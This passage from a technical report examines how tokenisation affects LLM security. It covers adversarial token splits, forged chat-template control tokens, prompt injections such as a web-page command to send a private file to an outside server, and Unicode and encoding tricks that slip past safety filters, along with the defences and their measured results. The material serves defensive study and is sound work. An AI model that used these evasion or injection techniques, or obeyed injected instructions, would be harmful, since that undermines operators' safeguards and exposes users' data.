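| OLMo 2 7B, untrained | 40.0% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| – matching probabilities | 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| – matching internal states | 3.8% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
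| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 38.5% | 53.2% | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| – matching probabilities | 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| – matching internal states | 4.0% | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

The protection was strong in all three families, but the two smaller models performed much worse after training. Gemma lost 54 points in school mathematics, which makes it hardly usable. A third version, which also matches internal states throughout the answer, reduced performance less. Gemma lost 7.7 points on GSM8K and 13.7 on IFEval, and 9.5% of replies were still unsafe.

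Another AI model judged the replies and was too strict. A hand check of 56 replies it had called unsafe in an earlier round of the experiment found that only 39 were harmful. A second judge gave lower rates throughout but still rated every trained model safer than the untrained one, so the trained models' better safety ranking is reliable even if the exact percentages are not.

The training mixture needed both harmful and harmless prompts. Before training, OLMo gave unsafe replies to 40.0% of the harmful requests. Training on the mixture reduced this to 2.0%, but training on harmless prompts alone reduced it only to 31.5%, even though it removed about three quarters of the difference between the model's final internal states for canonical and randomly split harmful prompts. The remaining difference apparently included the part that matters for refusing, since the probe for harmful requests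 was still right only 33.3% of the time. After training on harmful requests alone, the model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

Using more splits of each prompt did not make up for having fewer prompts either. When the researchers matched probabilities on an eighth as many distinct prompts, with more splits of each to keep the total the same, Llama was much easier to attack than after the full training.

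Consistency training also had mixed effects on other attacks. Matching probabilities made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to an attack that adds misleading text to the prompt, raising Gemma's rate of unsafe replies from 46.5% to 73.5%. Matching internal states at the end of the prompt lowered the rate in all three model families. A developer would therefore have to test the trained model against a range of attacks, not just unusual splits.

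### Comparing the defences

A company that runs a model on its own servers has a much simpler option, which is to accept only text and encode it itself. An outsider then can't directly choose the split, because the same text always produces the same canonical tokens. If the service has to accept token numbers, it can decode them and re-encode the resulting text. A request sent as l + o + w + est becomes "lowest" and then low + est. The server should decode the whole sequence at once to avoid garbling characters.

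Re-encoding requires control of the interface but not access to the model's weights. It does not change the model's accuracy on canonical prompts, but users can no longer choose a better split for arithmetic unless the service offers that option.

Re-encoding does not protect against attacks that change the text. Misspelled words, for example, have unusual tokens even in canonical form. Wolf and colleagues found that random spelling errors raised the share of unsafe replies from OLMo from 0% to 19.5%. After consistency training on the mixture, the share was 1% or less, although the training included no spelling errors. So a company that already re-encodes its input might still have reason to train for consistency.

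An older proposal was to make the split unpredictable. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this against attacks that append a nonsense string to a harmful request, on the theory that the string depends on an exact sequence of tokens. They used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips merges while encoding. If it skips the merge of "e" and "s", "lowest" becomes low + e + s + t, because "est" can only be built from "es".

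Skipping 40% of merges cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna, an early open chat model, and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. The random splits also weakened refusals when there was no attack, and Vicuna's rate of unsafe replies rose from 6% to 11%. Answer quality fell too. Jain and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models on such splits so that they would learn to refuse however the text is split, which is close to what consistency training now does.

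| Defence | What the defender must control | What it assumes about the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding text on the server | The interface | Can reach the model only through that interface |
| Random retokenisation | The encoding step | Cannot predict the split or bypass that step |
| Consistency training | The weights, and enough computing power to train them | May choose the tokens, but does not retrain the model |

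For a hosted model, re-encoding is the best first defence against splits chosen by an attacker, because it removes them completely and adds very little overhead. There is now little reason to use random retokenisation, since it moves every user's prompt away from the tokenisation in which refusals work best.

Anyone who runs a model with open weights can feed it whatever tokens they like. Of the three defences, only consistency training is built into the weights. It can protect an application whose operator lets users send token numbers without re-encoding them. It offers much less protection against someone who holds the weights because, as Jain and colleagues point out, that person can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning and doesn't need an unusual split.

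## Can special tokens keep instructions apart from untrusted text?

When a server encodes all text itself, outsiders can no longer choose how their text is split into tokens, but the model still has to identify the source of each message. A chat template marks the source by placing special tokens around the message. These tokens help only if outsiders cannot produce them, which the tokeniser can enforce, and if the model acts on them, which it can only learn through training.

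### How a chat template labels messages

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a template called harmony (OpenAI, 2025) and do not work properly without it. A basic message has five parts: a start token, a header that names the role, a token that ends the header, the text, and an end token. For the question "What is 2 + 2?", the header is the word "user". The program then adds another start token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

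OpenAI gives the token numbers for a complete reply to this question:

| Part of the reply | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| Marker before a channel name | 200005 |
| "analysis" | 35644 |
| Marker that ends the header | 200008 |
| 18 tokens of reasoning | 1844, 31064, …, 6052, 13 |
| Marker that ends the message | 200007 |
| Marker that starts a message | 200006 |
| "assistant" | 173781 |
| Marker before a channel name | 200005 |
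| "final" | 17196 |
| Marker that ends the header | 200008 |
| "2 + 2 = 4." | 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13 |
| Marker that ends the reply | 200002 |

Seven of the 36 tokens are control tokens, the special tokens that a template uses to mark structure. Their numbers are all above 199,997, the highest number that merging can produce in this vocabulary.

The other 29 are ordinary tokens, including the names of the role and the channels, which separate the model's reasoning from the answer meant for the user. Anyone can type the word "assistant", but it names a role here only because it follows token 200006. The security of the labels therefore depends on a few reserved token IDs.

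Harmony has five roles, which OpenAI ranks from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A system message holds settings such as the date, a developer message holds the application's instructions, and a tool message brings in outside material such as a search result. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. It has to learn this ranking in training, because the token sequence includes the names of the roles but not their ranks.

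### When ordinary text becomes a control token

Each control token has a written name, often a word enclosed in vertical bars and angle brackets. The easiest way to apply a template is to write these names and all the messages into one string. The program then encodes the string with special parsing on, a setting that makes the tokeniser replace each name with its reserved number. But the tokeniser does this wherever a name occurs, even inside a user's message. An outsider can therefore put these names in their text to end the current message and start another that seems to come from someone with more authority.

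Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, who compared this flaw to SQL injection, a well-known weakness in websites. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and punctuation in the input turns part of it into a separate command.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same mistake from before the web. Early payphones signalled the end of a call with a 2,600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone, so people used it to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Database programmers have a similar remedy, the prepared statement, which takes the command and the visitor's input as separate arguments.

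Willison shows the flaw with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. With special parsing on, the marker that opens the assistant's turn becomes a single token, 32001. With it off, the same characters become six ordinary tokens:

529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958

The string `<|assistant|>` can be encoded as the single special token 32001 or as six ordinary tokens for an opening bracket, a vertical bar, the word "assistant" in two pieces, another bar and a closing bracket. The two versions look the same on a screen, but only 32001 maps to the embedding that the model has learned to associate with the start of a reply. Willison wrote that many programs failed to distinguish between the two.

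### Encoding a conversation safely

A program can avoid the flaw by never parsing control tokens out of text:

1. Keep each message as a separate piece of text, with a record of its role.
2. Encode each piece with special parsing off.
3. Take the control tokens from a fixed table, by number.
4. Join all the numbers in the order that the template requires.

In harmony, a user's message then becomes 200006, followed by the token for "user", 200008, the encoded text, and 200007. If the text includes the name of a control token, perhaps because the user is asking how chat templates work, the name doesn't have to be deleted, because the model receives it as ordinary tokens and can still discuss it.

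Some libraries already divide the work this way. A tokeniser in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has one function that returns a control token's number and another that encodes text.

Re-encoding, the defence against unusual splits, can also turn untrusted text into special tokens. Suppose a message to Phi-3-mini contains the six ordinary tokens above. If the server decodes the whole conversation and encodes it again with special parsing on, those six tokens become the special token 32001. The server should instead re-encode each message separately, with special parsing off.

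The two most common tokeniser libraries have opposite defaults. OpenAI's tiktoken raises an error if the text contains the name of a special token, which forces the developer to decide what should happen. The error can stop a program that doesn't handle it. Setting the list of disallowed tokens to empty prevents the error and is safe for untrusted text, because the library then encodes the name as ordinary text. Allowing all special tokens also prevents the error, but it is unsafe for untrusted text because the library then produces the control token. A developer can also call a separate function that always treats text as ordinary.

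Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to run open models, turns the names of special tokens in text into control tokens unless the developer turns on the split_special_tokens option. The option has existed since August 2023 but is still off by default in version 5.8.1, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, and in the development version, according to its *Tokenizer*.

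Willison thought the library's function for applying chat templates should handle the problem correctly, but wanted confirmation. It may not, because Hugging Face describes a chat template as a string that formats the messages. If a program fills in the template and then encodes the result, the tokeniser cannot distinguish the template's markers from those in a user's text. Switching on split_special_tokens at that stage would break up both.

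Developers can check any library by counting the control tokens it produces. In the harmony format, one developer message and one user message should produce six control tokens, plus one to open the reply. If the count rises above seven when the user's message contains the name of a control token, the library is converting untrusted text into control tokens.

### What the tokeniser can guarantee

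Let R be the set of reserved numbers, and let E(u) be the token sequence for a text u with special parsing off. The safe procedure guarantees that

for every text u, no token in E(u) belongs to R.

This holds because no merge rule produces a reserved number. In its instructions for tiktoken, OpenAI shows how to add two chat markers to cl100k_base, as numbers 100264 and 100265, without changing the merges. The control tokens in the final sequence are therefore exactly those that the program inserted, whatever an outsider writes.

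The guarantee has two conditions. First, outsiders must send only text, because anyone who can send token numbers can include a reserved one. A service that accepts token numbers should reject any that belong to R. Second, the program must put each text in the right place. If a developer pastes a web page into the developer message, the page gets the developer's rank, and the tokeniser cannot detect the mistake.

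None of this makes the model keep instructions separate from untrusted text. A control token has a row in the embedding table like any other token, and attention mixes its effect with that of everything else in the conversation. Untrusted text can also look like a control token without producing its token ID.

A near copy of a marker can have the same effect on a model as the real one. The StruQ experiments included Llama 7B and Mistral 7B models that had no reserved tokens and were trained on a format that marked the instruction and the data with ordinary text. When injected text copied these markers exactly, the models obeyed it 96% of the time. The best of nine slightly altered versions, with changes such as a typo or different capital letters, also succeeded 96% of the time.

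### Training a model to respect the markers

StruQ combines reserved tokens with training that teaches a model to ignore instructions in the data. It replaces the markers of a common text format with five reserved tokens, and a separate program removes the names of those tokens from untrusted text. The program repeats this until nothing changes, because removing one string can create another, as when removing "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". It also removes double hash signs, a minor drawback for documents that use them for headings.

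A newly added token starts with an untrained embedding, like a token that never occurs in training. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone did not fix this, so they gave each new token the embedding of a similar ordinary one. For example, the token that replaces the word "instruction" starts with the embedding of "instruction".

They then fine-tuned the model on a modified set of example questions and answers. They left half the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an unrelated instruction to the data, and in the other quarter they also added fake markers to make that instruction look like a new request. Examples without any data stayed unchanged. The correct answer always followed only the trusted instruction.

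The table shows how often injected instructions succeeded in a test with 208 tasks.

| Type of attack | Llama 7B | Llama with StruQ | Mistral 7B | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Near copies (best of nine) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text written by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text found by searching with the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

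StruQ stopped almost all handwritten attacks, and the model still answered ordinary requests about as well as before. Attacks that a program had optimised against the model succeeded more often, and those that used the model's gradients still worked more than half the time.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ's training goal was incomplete. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer, but a language model has so many possible answers that this does little to lower the probability of obeying the injection. SecAlign therefore shows the model both a good answer, which follows the trusted instruction, and a bad one, which follows the injected instruction. Its loss is

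L = −log σ(β(Δ − Δ′))

where Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the good answer, Δ′ is the same for the bad answer, β is 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training leaves the good answer alone and lowers the log-probability of the bad one by 20, the loss falls to about 0.13.

The strongest attack in the SecAlign tests succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral 7B Instruct and 97% on Llama 3 8B Instruct. StruQ lowered these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. Quality stayed the same with SecAlign, while StruQ lowered Llama's quality score by about 4.5 points. But the standard test was narrow. The injected instruction asked the model to print a particular word, and the attack counted as successful if the reply began with that word.

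### What happened when attackers adapted

These results did not hold against attacks designed with the defences in mind. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked the model's attention directly and reached success rates of up to 70% on StruQ and SecAlign. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model's weights and the entire prompt, which is often unrealistic. But the attacker in the SecAlign tests also had access to the weights, so the higher success rates came largely from a better attack.

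Attackers do not need access to the weights. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested a later version, SecAlign++, with an attacker model that learned by trial and error from the target's responses. The attacker succeeded 82% of the time against a defended Llama 3.3 70B and 85% against a defended gpt-oss-20b.

On a fixed set of attacks, the same defended models had failure rates of 5% and 0%. The undefended gpt-oss-20b also had a 0% failure rate on that set, although the adaptive attacker succeeded against it 97% of the time. A low failure rate on a fixed set may therefore mean only that the attacks are too familiar or too weak.

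SecAlign++ also had side effects that its usual quality tests had not revealed. Shilov and colleagues gave Llama school mathematics problems with one worked example in each prompt. The model solved 93.7% of them without SecAlign++ but only 2.0% with it, even though the two versions did about equally well when there was no example. They suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow set of single questions taught the model habits that fail on longer prompts.

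### Role probes

Training might fail because the model does not identify where a text comes from, or because it identifies the source but follows the text anyway. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) introduces role probes to tell these explanations apart. The probes use a model's internal state at each token to estimate which role the model assigns to that token.

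Ordinary conversations would make poor training material for such a probe. Text in a user's message usually sounds like a user, so a probe could learn to recognise the writing style instead of the label. Ye and colleagues avoided this as follows:

1. Take ordinary web text that contains no conversation. They used 1,250 passages for each model.
2. Put the same passage inside the control tokens for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.
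3. Record the model's internal state at each token.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the role from that state.

Because the words are identical in all five versions, the probe can only learn the difference that the labels make.

They then applied the probe for gpt-oss-20b to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. When they removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside a user's message, the reasoning scored 85%, and its probability of being user text was only 2%. The style of the text influenced the probe far more than the label did.

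The pattern also appeared with other roles and models. In 200 real conversations, Ye and colleagues moved user-written text into tool messages, which should rank lowest. Across four models, the probes still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. In another test, text at the start of a prompt scored highly as a system message, but the score fell steadily for text further into the prompt. Inserting more system markers did not raise it again.

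To see whether this confusion affects behaviour, they gave an agent (a model that can use tools) 1,000 web pages to summarise, each with an injected command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. The agent obeyed in 2% of the attempts where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and in 70% of those where it gave the highest.

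This is a correlation, and the surrounding text might have persuaded the agent for some other reason. Ye and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, the role claimed in the text, and the probe's score still predicted success. A separate experiment gives better evidence of cause. When they rephrased injected text that sounded like a model's own reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

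A linear probe reads one pattern in a model's internal state. Style and labels both affect that pattern, but another part of the state could still hold information that distinguishes them, so the probe results don't prove that the model has lost all trace of the labels. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave differently. When Ye and colleagues attacked models with a plain injected command, most of the models obeyed it no more than 2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to models having memorised familiar attacks, which would explain why the models did much worse against an unfamiliar one.

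### Marking trust in every token

Control tokens mark where a message starts and ends, but the tokens between them are not individually labelled. The token " my" has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a web page. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that this design can never guarantee complete protection.

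Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could guess a text's source from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of the two kinds of text differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible guesser is wrong 5% of the time.

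Instructions and untrusted text clearly overlap in the embedding table, because they share most of their words. Deeper in the model, where attention has added context, Pant and colleagues' proof has to assume that they overlap. The proof also assumes that an attacker can forge the markers in a prompt. With safe encoding, however, an outsider cannot forge a reserved token, so the full sequence identifies the source of each text. It is still hard to get the model to carry that information to every token and act on it. The result is a good reason not to promise perfect protection, but it does not predict how often a particular model will fail.

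*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) labels each token directly as instruction or data. It leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of untrusted data by 90 degrees. The program divides the numbers in an embedding into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to work with it. The program must also know which text is data, as it must for any chat template.

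Zverev and colleagues tested this on several open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In each test, the model had to follow an unrelated instruction if it appeared in the trusted part and ignore it if it appeared in the data. ASIDE improved the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning with special tokens and an explanatory prompt. The average success rate of prompt injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, even though the training data contained no attacks. The gains were uneven, and on one benchmark Llama 2 7B became slightly easier to attack.

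Their probes suggest why it helps. In ordinary models, a classifier needed several layers before it could reliably tell instructions from data. In the ASIDE model, the classifier was right every time from the start. To check that the rotation mattered, they removed it from only the injected text's embeddings, and the model followed the injection almost twice as often.

So the ordinary models did hold information about a text's role after a few layers. This does not contradict Ye and colleagues, who tested what happens when style and label conflict. A model may have the right information and still not use it when misleading text gives a stronger signal. Putting a label in every token is a sensible remedy because the label is present throughout the message, however far away the control token is.

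ASIDE has so far worked much better on single questions than in agents. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-20b, the model completed only 10% of tasks on one agent benchmark and almost none on three others, because it could not use its tools properly. Three of ASIDE's developers were on that team, which makes bias against the method less likely.

Shilov and colleagues propose labelling every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template, and using the labels to control attention. A model has many attention heads, and each assigns weights to earlier tokens that set how much it draws on them. The method multiplies a head's weight for each kind of token by a learned number between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose a head gives 45% of its attention to trusted text, 45% to untrusted text and 10% to the template, and the learned numbers are 1, 0.1 and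 0.9. The products are 0.45, 0.045 and 0.09. After rescaling, trusted text receives 77% of the attention, untrusted text 8% and the template 15%.

Because each head has its own numbers, some heads can still attend closely to untrusted text while others give it little weight, so the model can summarise a web page without following instructions in it. This adds only 18,432 numbers to gpt-oss-20b and leaves the original weights unchanged. If all the text has the same label, the multipliers cancel out and the model behaves as it did before.

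The strongest adaptive attacker that did not need access to the weights succeeded 10% of the time against gpt-oss-20b with this method, and 1% against Llama 3.3 70B. Scores on standard tests fell by at most about two points. An attacker with access to the weights needed roughly three times as much computation to succeed half the time, so an attack is harder but still possible. The lower success rates may also overstate how well the method works, because the attacker trained directly against it rarely succeeded and so had few successes to learn from. A better attacker might succeed more often.

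Labelling every token looks more promising than relying on a few markers, at least in this comparison. It also needs the tokeniser's guarantee, because the program must know where each piece of text came from to label its tokens. But neither ASIDE nor the attention method fully prevents untrusted text from influencing a decision. Even an attention head that focuses mostly on other tokens gives untrusted ones some weight.

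Pant and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply if software outside the model decides which actions to allow. For example, an e-mail assistant could draft messages while a separate program blocked e-mails to any address the user had not approved. An injected instruction might still distort the assistant's summary of an e-mail, but it could not make the assistant send the user's messages to an unapproved address.

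## Can a safety filter and a model read the same text differently?

Many services use a separate safety filter to inspect the text that goes into and comes out of a model. The filter is often a small language model that classifies each message as harmful or harmless. It usually has its own tokeniser, with a different vocabulary from the main model's, so the two can split the same text into different tokens.

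*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 tokenisers, using examples such as the ordinary Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's"). GPT-4o's tokeniser splits it into ine + ğ + in, while the tokeniser of mBERT, an older multilingual model, replaces the whole word with its "unknown" token. A filter built on mBERT would have no information about the word except its position.

Some filters process different characters from the main model. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) translates prompts into English, then splits them with the tokeniser of DistilBERT, a small model that ignores capitalisation. This means one English filter can cover more than 100 languages, but it checks a translation of the prompt the main model answers.

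Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, found that slightly changing the spelling of words can make a filter misclassify a message that the main model still understands. Filters with BPE or WordPiece tokenisers were vulnerable, but those with Unigram tokenisers were not. WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it chooses merges by how well they help to predict the training text. Unigram starts with a large list of pieces, removes the least useful ones, and tokenises new text by comparing the probabilities of different ways to split the whole text. Each model family tends to use one type of tokeniser, so an operator can often tell from a filter's model family whether it is at risk. The research paper on the same finding, *TokenBreak* (2025), proposes a defence that does not require retraining the filter.

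A Unigram tokeniser does not protect against misspelling in general. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenisers. English spelling errors cut accuracy by 13% with the Unigram tokeniser of a model called XGLM, and by 12% with GPT-4o's BPE tokeniser. (These and the later figures from this experiment are relative to accuracy on the unaltered questions.)

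### Invisible characters and look-alike letters

Unicode often has several ways to write text that looks the same on a screen. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а have different code points, and a zero-width space is invisible. Merge rules match exact bytes, so an English word that contains a Cyrillic letter or an invisible character splits into shorter tokens.

Normalisation converts alternative forms of a text to a standard one before the tokeniser runs. NFC, one of Unicode's standard forms, combines letters and accents into single characters where possible. NFKC does the same and also replaces styled characters with plain ones.

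| Text | UTF-8 bytes | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| e followed by a combining accent | 65 CC 81 | é (C3 A9) | é (C3 A9) |
| Superscript ² | C2 B2 | unchanged | 2 |
| Full-width Ａ | EF BC A1 | unchanged | A |
| Cyrillic а | D0 B0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space | E2 80 8B | unchanged | unchanged |

Neither form converts look-alike letters or removes zero-width spaces, so a program needs extra rules for both. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-generated text, therefore has its own table of look-alikes. The paper found that text should be cleaned only when the detector is in use, because cleaning the training text as well removed the altered examples that the detector could have learned from.

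The GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 tokenisers do not normalise Unicode text, while Qwen 3's applies NFC and XGLM's applies NFKC. GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen keep zero-width characters as tokens, but mBERT and XGLM remove or replace them. A filter that uses a tokeniser like mBERT's can therefore lose a character that the main model receives.

Altıntaş and colleagues found that styled Unicode characters cut accuracy by an average of 53%. The drop was 11% with XGLM's tokeniser, the only one of the 14 tested that applies NFKC normalisation. Look-alike letters cut accuracy by an average of 11%. Zero-width characters cut it by 24% in Farsi but made almost no difference in Chinese.

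Thorough cleaning can stop most attacks of this kind, at least when the defender knows which attacks to expect. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tests sanitisers, programs that clean untrusted text, against text meant to steer a model's choice between several options. One sanitiser cut the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5% in one set of tests and from 36.2% to 2.3% in another. It combines NFKC with rules for invisible and look-alike characters, but it also deletes suspicious sentences, so the Unicode rules may not account for the whole reduction. Its developers also wrote it with the list of attack types in mind. With another sanitiser, the success rates were 23.7% and 25.2%.

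Normalisation added less than 0.5% to processing time in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026). Fuller cleaning added 3.1% and stopped more attacks. Removing invisible text matters most when a model can use tools. According to *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), models that would otherwise ignore such text can use tools to decode it and may then follow its instructions.

But cleaning can damage legitimate text. NFKC turns x² into x2, and no program can then determine which one the user wrote. Farsi and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters to control how letters join, and some emoji use them to combine several pictures into one. The sanitiser in *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, deletes these joiners along with other zero-width characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* recommends targeting the specific patterns that hidden messages use instead of whole categories of characters.

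Some sanitisers also strip accents, which changes words in many languages. Altıntaş and colleagues rewrote Turkish and Italian questions as if the user had only an English keyboard, replacing ş with s, for example. Accuracy fell by 16% in Turkish and 18% in Italian. A program that converts every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter would also garble ordinary Russian. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) suggests flagging words that mix scripts, which would not flag words written entirely in Cyrillic.

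### Counting characters per token

BPE also gives defenders a cheap way to detect some disguised text. A large model can often understand a message in a simple code that its filter cannot interpret. But encoded text contains few of the strings that were common in the tokeniser's training text, so it usually splits into many short tokens. This lowers the number of characters per token, or CPT:

CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

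The sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." has 60 characters. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits it into 16 tokens (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026, *How Long Is a Piece of String?*), which is 3.75 characters per token (CPT).

The same sentence in binary, with eight digits per character and a space between groups, has 60 × 8 + 59 = 539 characters. Pre-tokenisation splits each group of eight digits into three chunks and makes each space a separate chunk. This gives 60 × 3 + 59 = 239 chunks, and so at least 239 tokens. The CPT is therefore at most 539/239 ≈ 2.26.

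In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) built a filter based on this difference. They collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways: binary, Base64 (a common way of writing data as text), reversed text, a cipher that shifts each letter by three places, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. In one example, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in the cipher, so its characters per token (CPT) fell from 4.79 to 2.09.

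For each tokeniser, they then chose the threshold that best separated plain prompts from encoded ones. The false-alarm rates in the last column are estimates from their other results, because they report only accuracy and a combined score.

| Tokeniser | CPT threshold | Accuracy | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
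| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

For GPT-4o, Zychlinski and Kainan compared prompts in each of five encodings with an equal number of plain prompts, and the filter's accuracy was 99.6% for four of the encodings. The identical scores suggest that the filter caught nearly every encoded prompt and misclassified the same plain ones each time. If so, the estimated error rate on plain prompts would be 0.8%, twice the overall rate of 0.4%, because half the prompts were plain.

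Even a false-alarm rate of 0.8% matters if encoded prompts are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts are encoded, a filter that catches them all also flags about 800 ordinary prompts, or eight for each encoded one. A low CPT is therefore a better reason to check a prompt more closely than to refuse it. The rate could also be higher on other data, because the researchers set and tested the thresholds on the same prompts.

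### Comparison with perplexity filters

An older kind of filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. For k tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/k) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, for example, the perplexity is 20. The filter flags a prompt, or a section of one, whose perplexity is too high. It has to run a language model to get the token probabilities, whereas the CPT filter only needs the tokens, which the service has to produce anyway.

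Zychlinski and Kainan measured perplexity with three small models and found that it did not clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones until they added characters per token (CPT). One likely reason perplexity alone was not enough is that encoded text can be quite predictable. In the binary sentence, each character is eight binary digits and takes four tokens, including the space. A model that recognised this format but gave 0 and 1 equal probability for every digit would have a perplexity of only about 256^(1/4) = 4, lower than for most ordinary prose.

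The graphs comparing CPT with perplexity don't include error rates, so they don't establish how much better CPT is. Perplexity can also detect some text that CPT misses, such as ordinary words in a random order, which have a normal CPT but are hard to predict.

### Where counting characters fails

Code can have a low CPT even when it isn't disguised. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test code, but *LoPace* (2026) reports 2.8 to 3.5 characters per token for code-heavy prompts, using GPT-4's tokeniser. GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92 falls within that range, although its tokeniser is different. CPT also depends on the type of code. Roberts and colleagues found that Python from a popular library had about as many characters per token as essays, but *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of malicious JavaScript packages, notes that random-looking strings split into more, smaller tokens. Legitimate programs also contain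 such strings, for instance as keys and identifiers.

The filter also works poorly in languages that need more tokens than English. Zychlinski and Kainan found that CPT could not reliably distinguish ordinary Chinese and Arabic from encoded English. They therefore add GPT-2's tokeniser, which often splits a Chinese or Arabic character between tokens. Decoding those tokens separately produces more characters than the original text had. For example, the three Chinese characters 你好吗 become six tokens that each decode to at least one character. The filter uses the extra characters to recognise such scripts and exempt them from the threshold, so it does not detect encoded Chinese or Arabic.

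Ukrainian could cause false alarms too. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) estimates that Ukrainian takes 68% to 121% more tokens than English, depending on the tokeniser. If English has a CPT of 4.5, Ukrainian text of the same length would have a CPT of roughly 2.0 to 2.7, which is below or close to every threshold in the table.

Zychlinski and Kainan report that the method works on inputs as short as about three tokens. They therefore suggest sliding a short window along a prompt to find encoded passages within ordinary text, and give an example with a five-token window. But short windows will also flag ordinary phrases such as "If I am in it", which has 13 characters and five tokens, giving a CPT of 2.6.

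Light changes to a text are harder to detect than a full encoding. The sentence about the fox would need five extra tokens before its CPT fell below 2.92. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests word-by-word detection of typing errors. A detector that looked for words with unusually many tokens had an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.75. Adding word rarity and predictability raised the score to between 0.77 and 0.81. Correcting the detected words did not significantly improve the models' accuracy in any of eight tests, and made it worse in one.

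Disguising a harmful request as a story or role-play in ordinary words does not lower its characters per token (CPT), because the text splits into tokens like any other prose. The filter therefore has to recognise the request's meaning.

### Giving the filter and the model the same text

These problems suggest the following order for the checks:

1. Keep the raw text, and make one normalised copy with rules that suit its script. NFC is usually the safer choice here because it preserves superscripts and other styled characters.
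2. Give that copy to both the filter and the model, with no further changes.
3. Have the filter also check a more heavily cleaned copy, with NFKC and look-alike letters converted. The model does not receive this copy, so the cleaning cannot damage its input.
4. If the CPT is low, try to decode the text and run the full safety check on the result.
5. Decode the model's reply as a whole, clean it in the same way, and check it before showing it to the user.

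*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) also recommends logging the characters that normalisation removes and raising an alert if the raw text contained hidden characters. Operators could use the log to see when the normalisation rules are damaging ordinary Farsi or Hindi.

Normalising text in several places can undo a protection. The *enclawed* sanitiser deletes zero-width characters, but later inserts one before certain code-block markers so that untrusted text cannot close the block around it. If another program cleaned the text again, it could delete that character and restore the marker.

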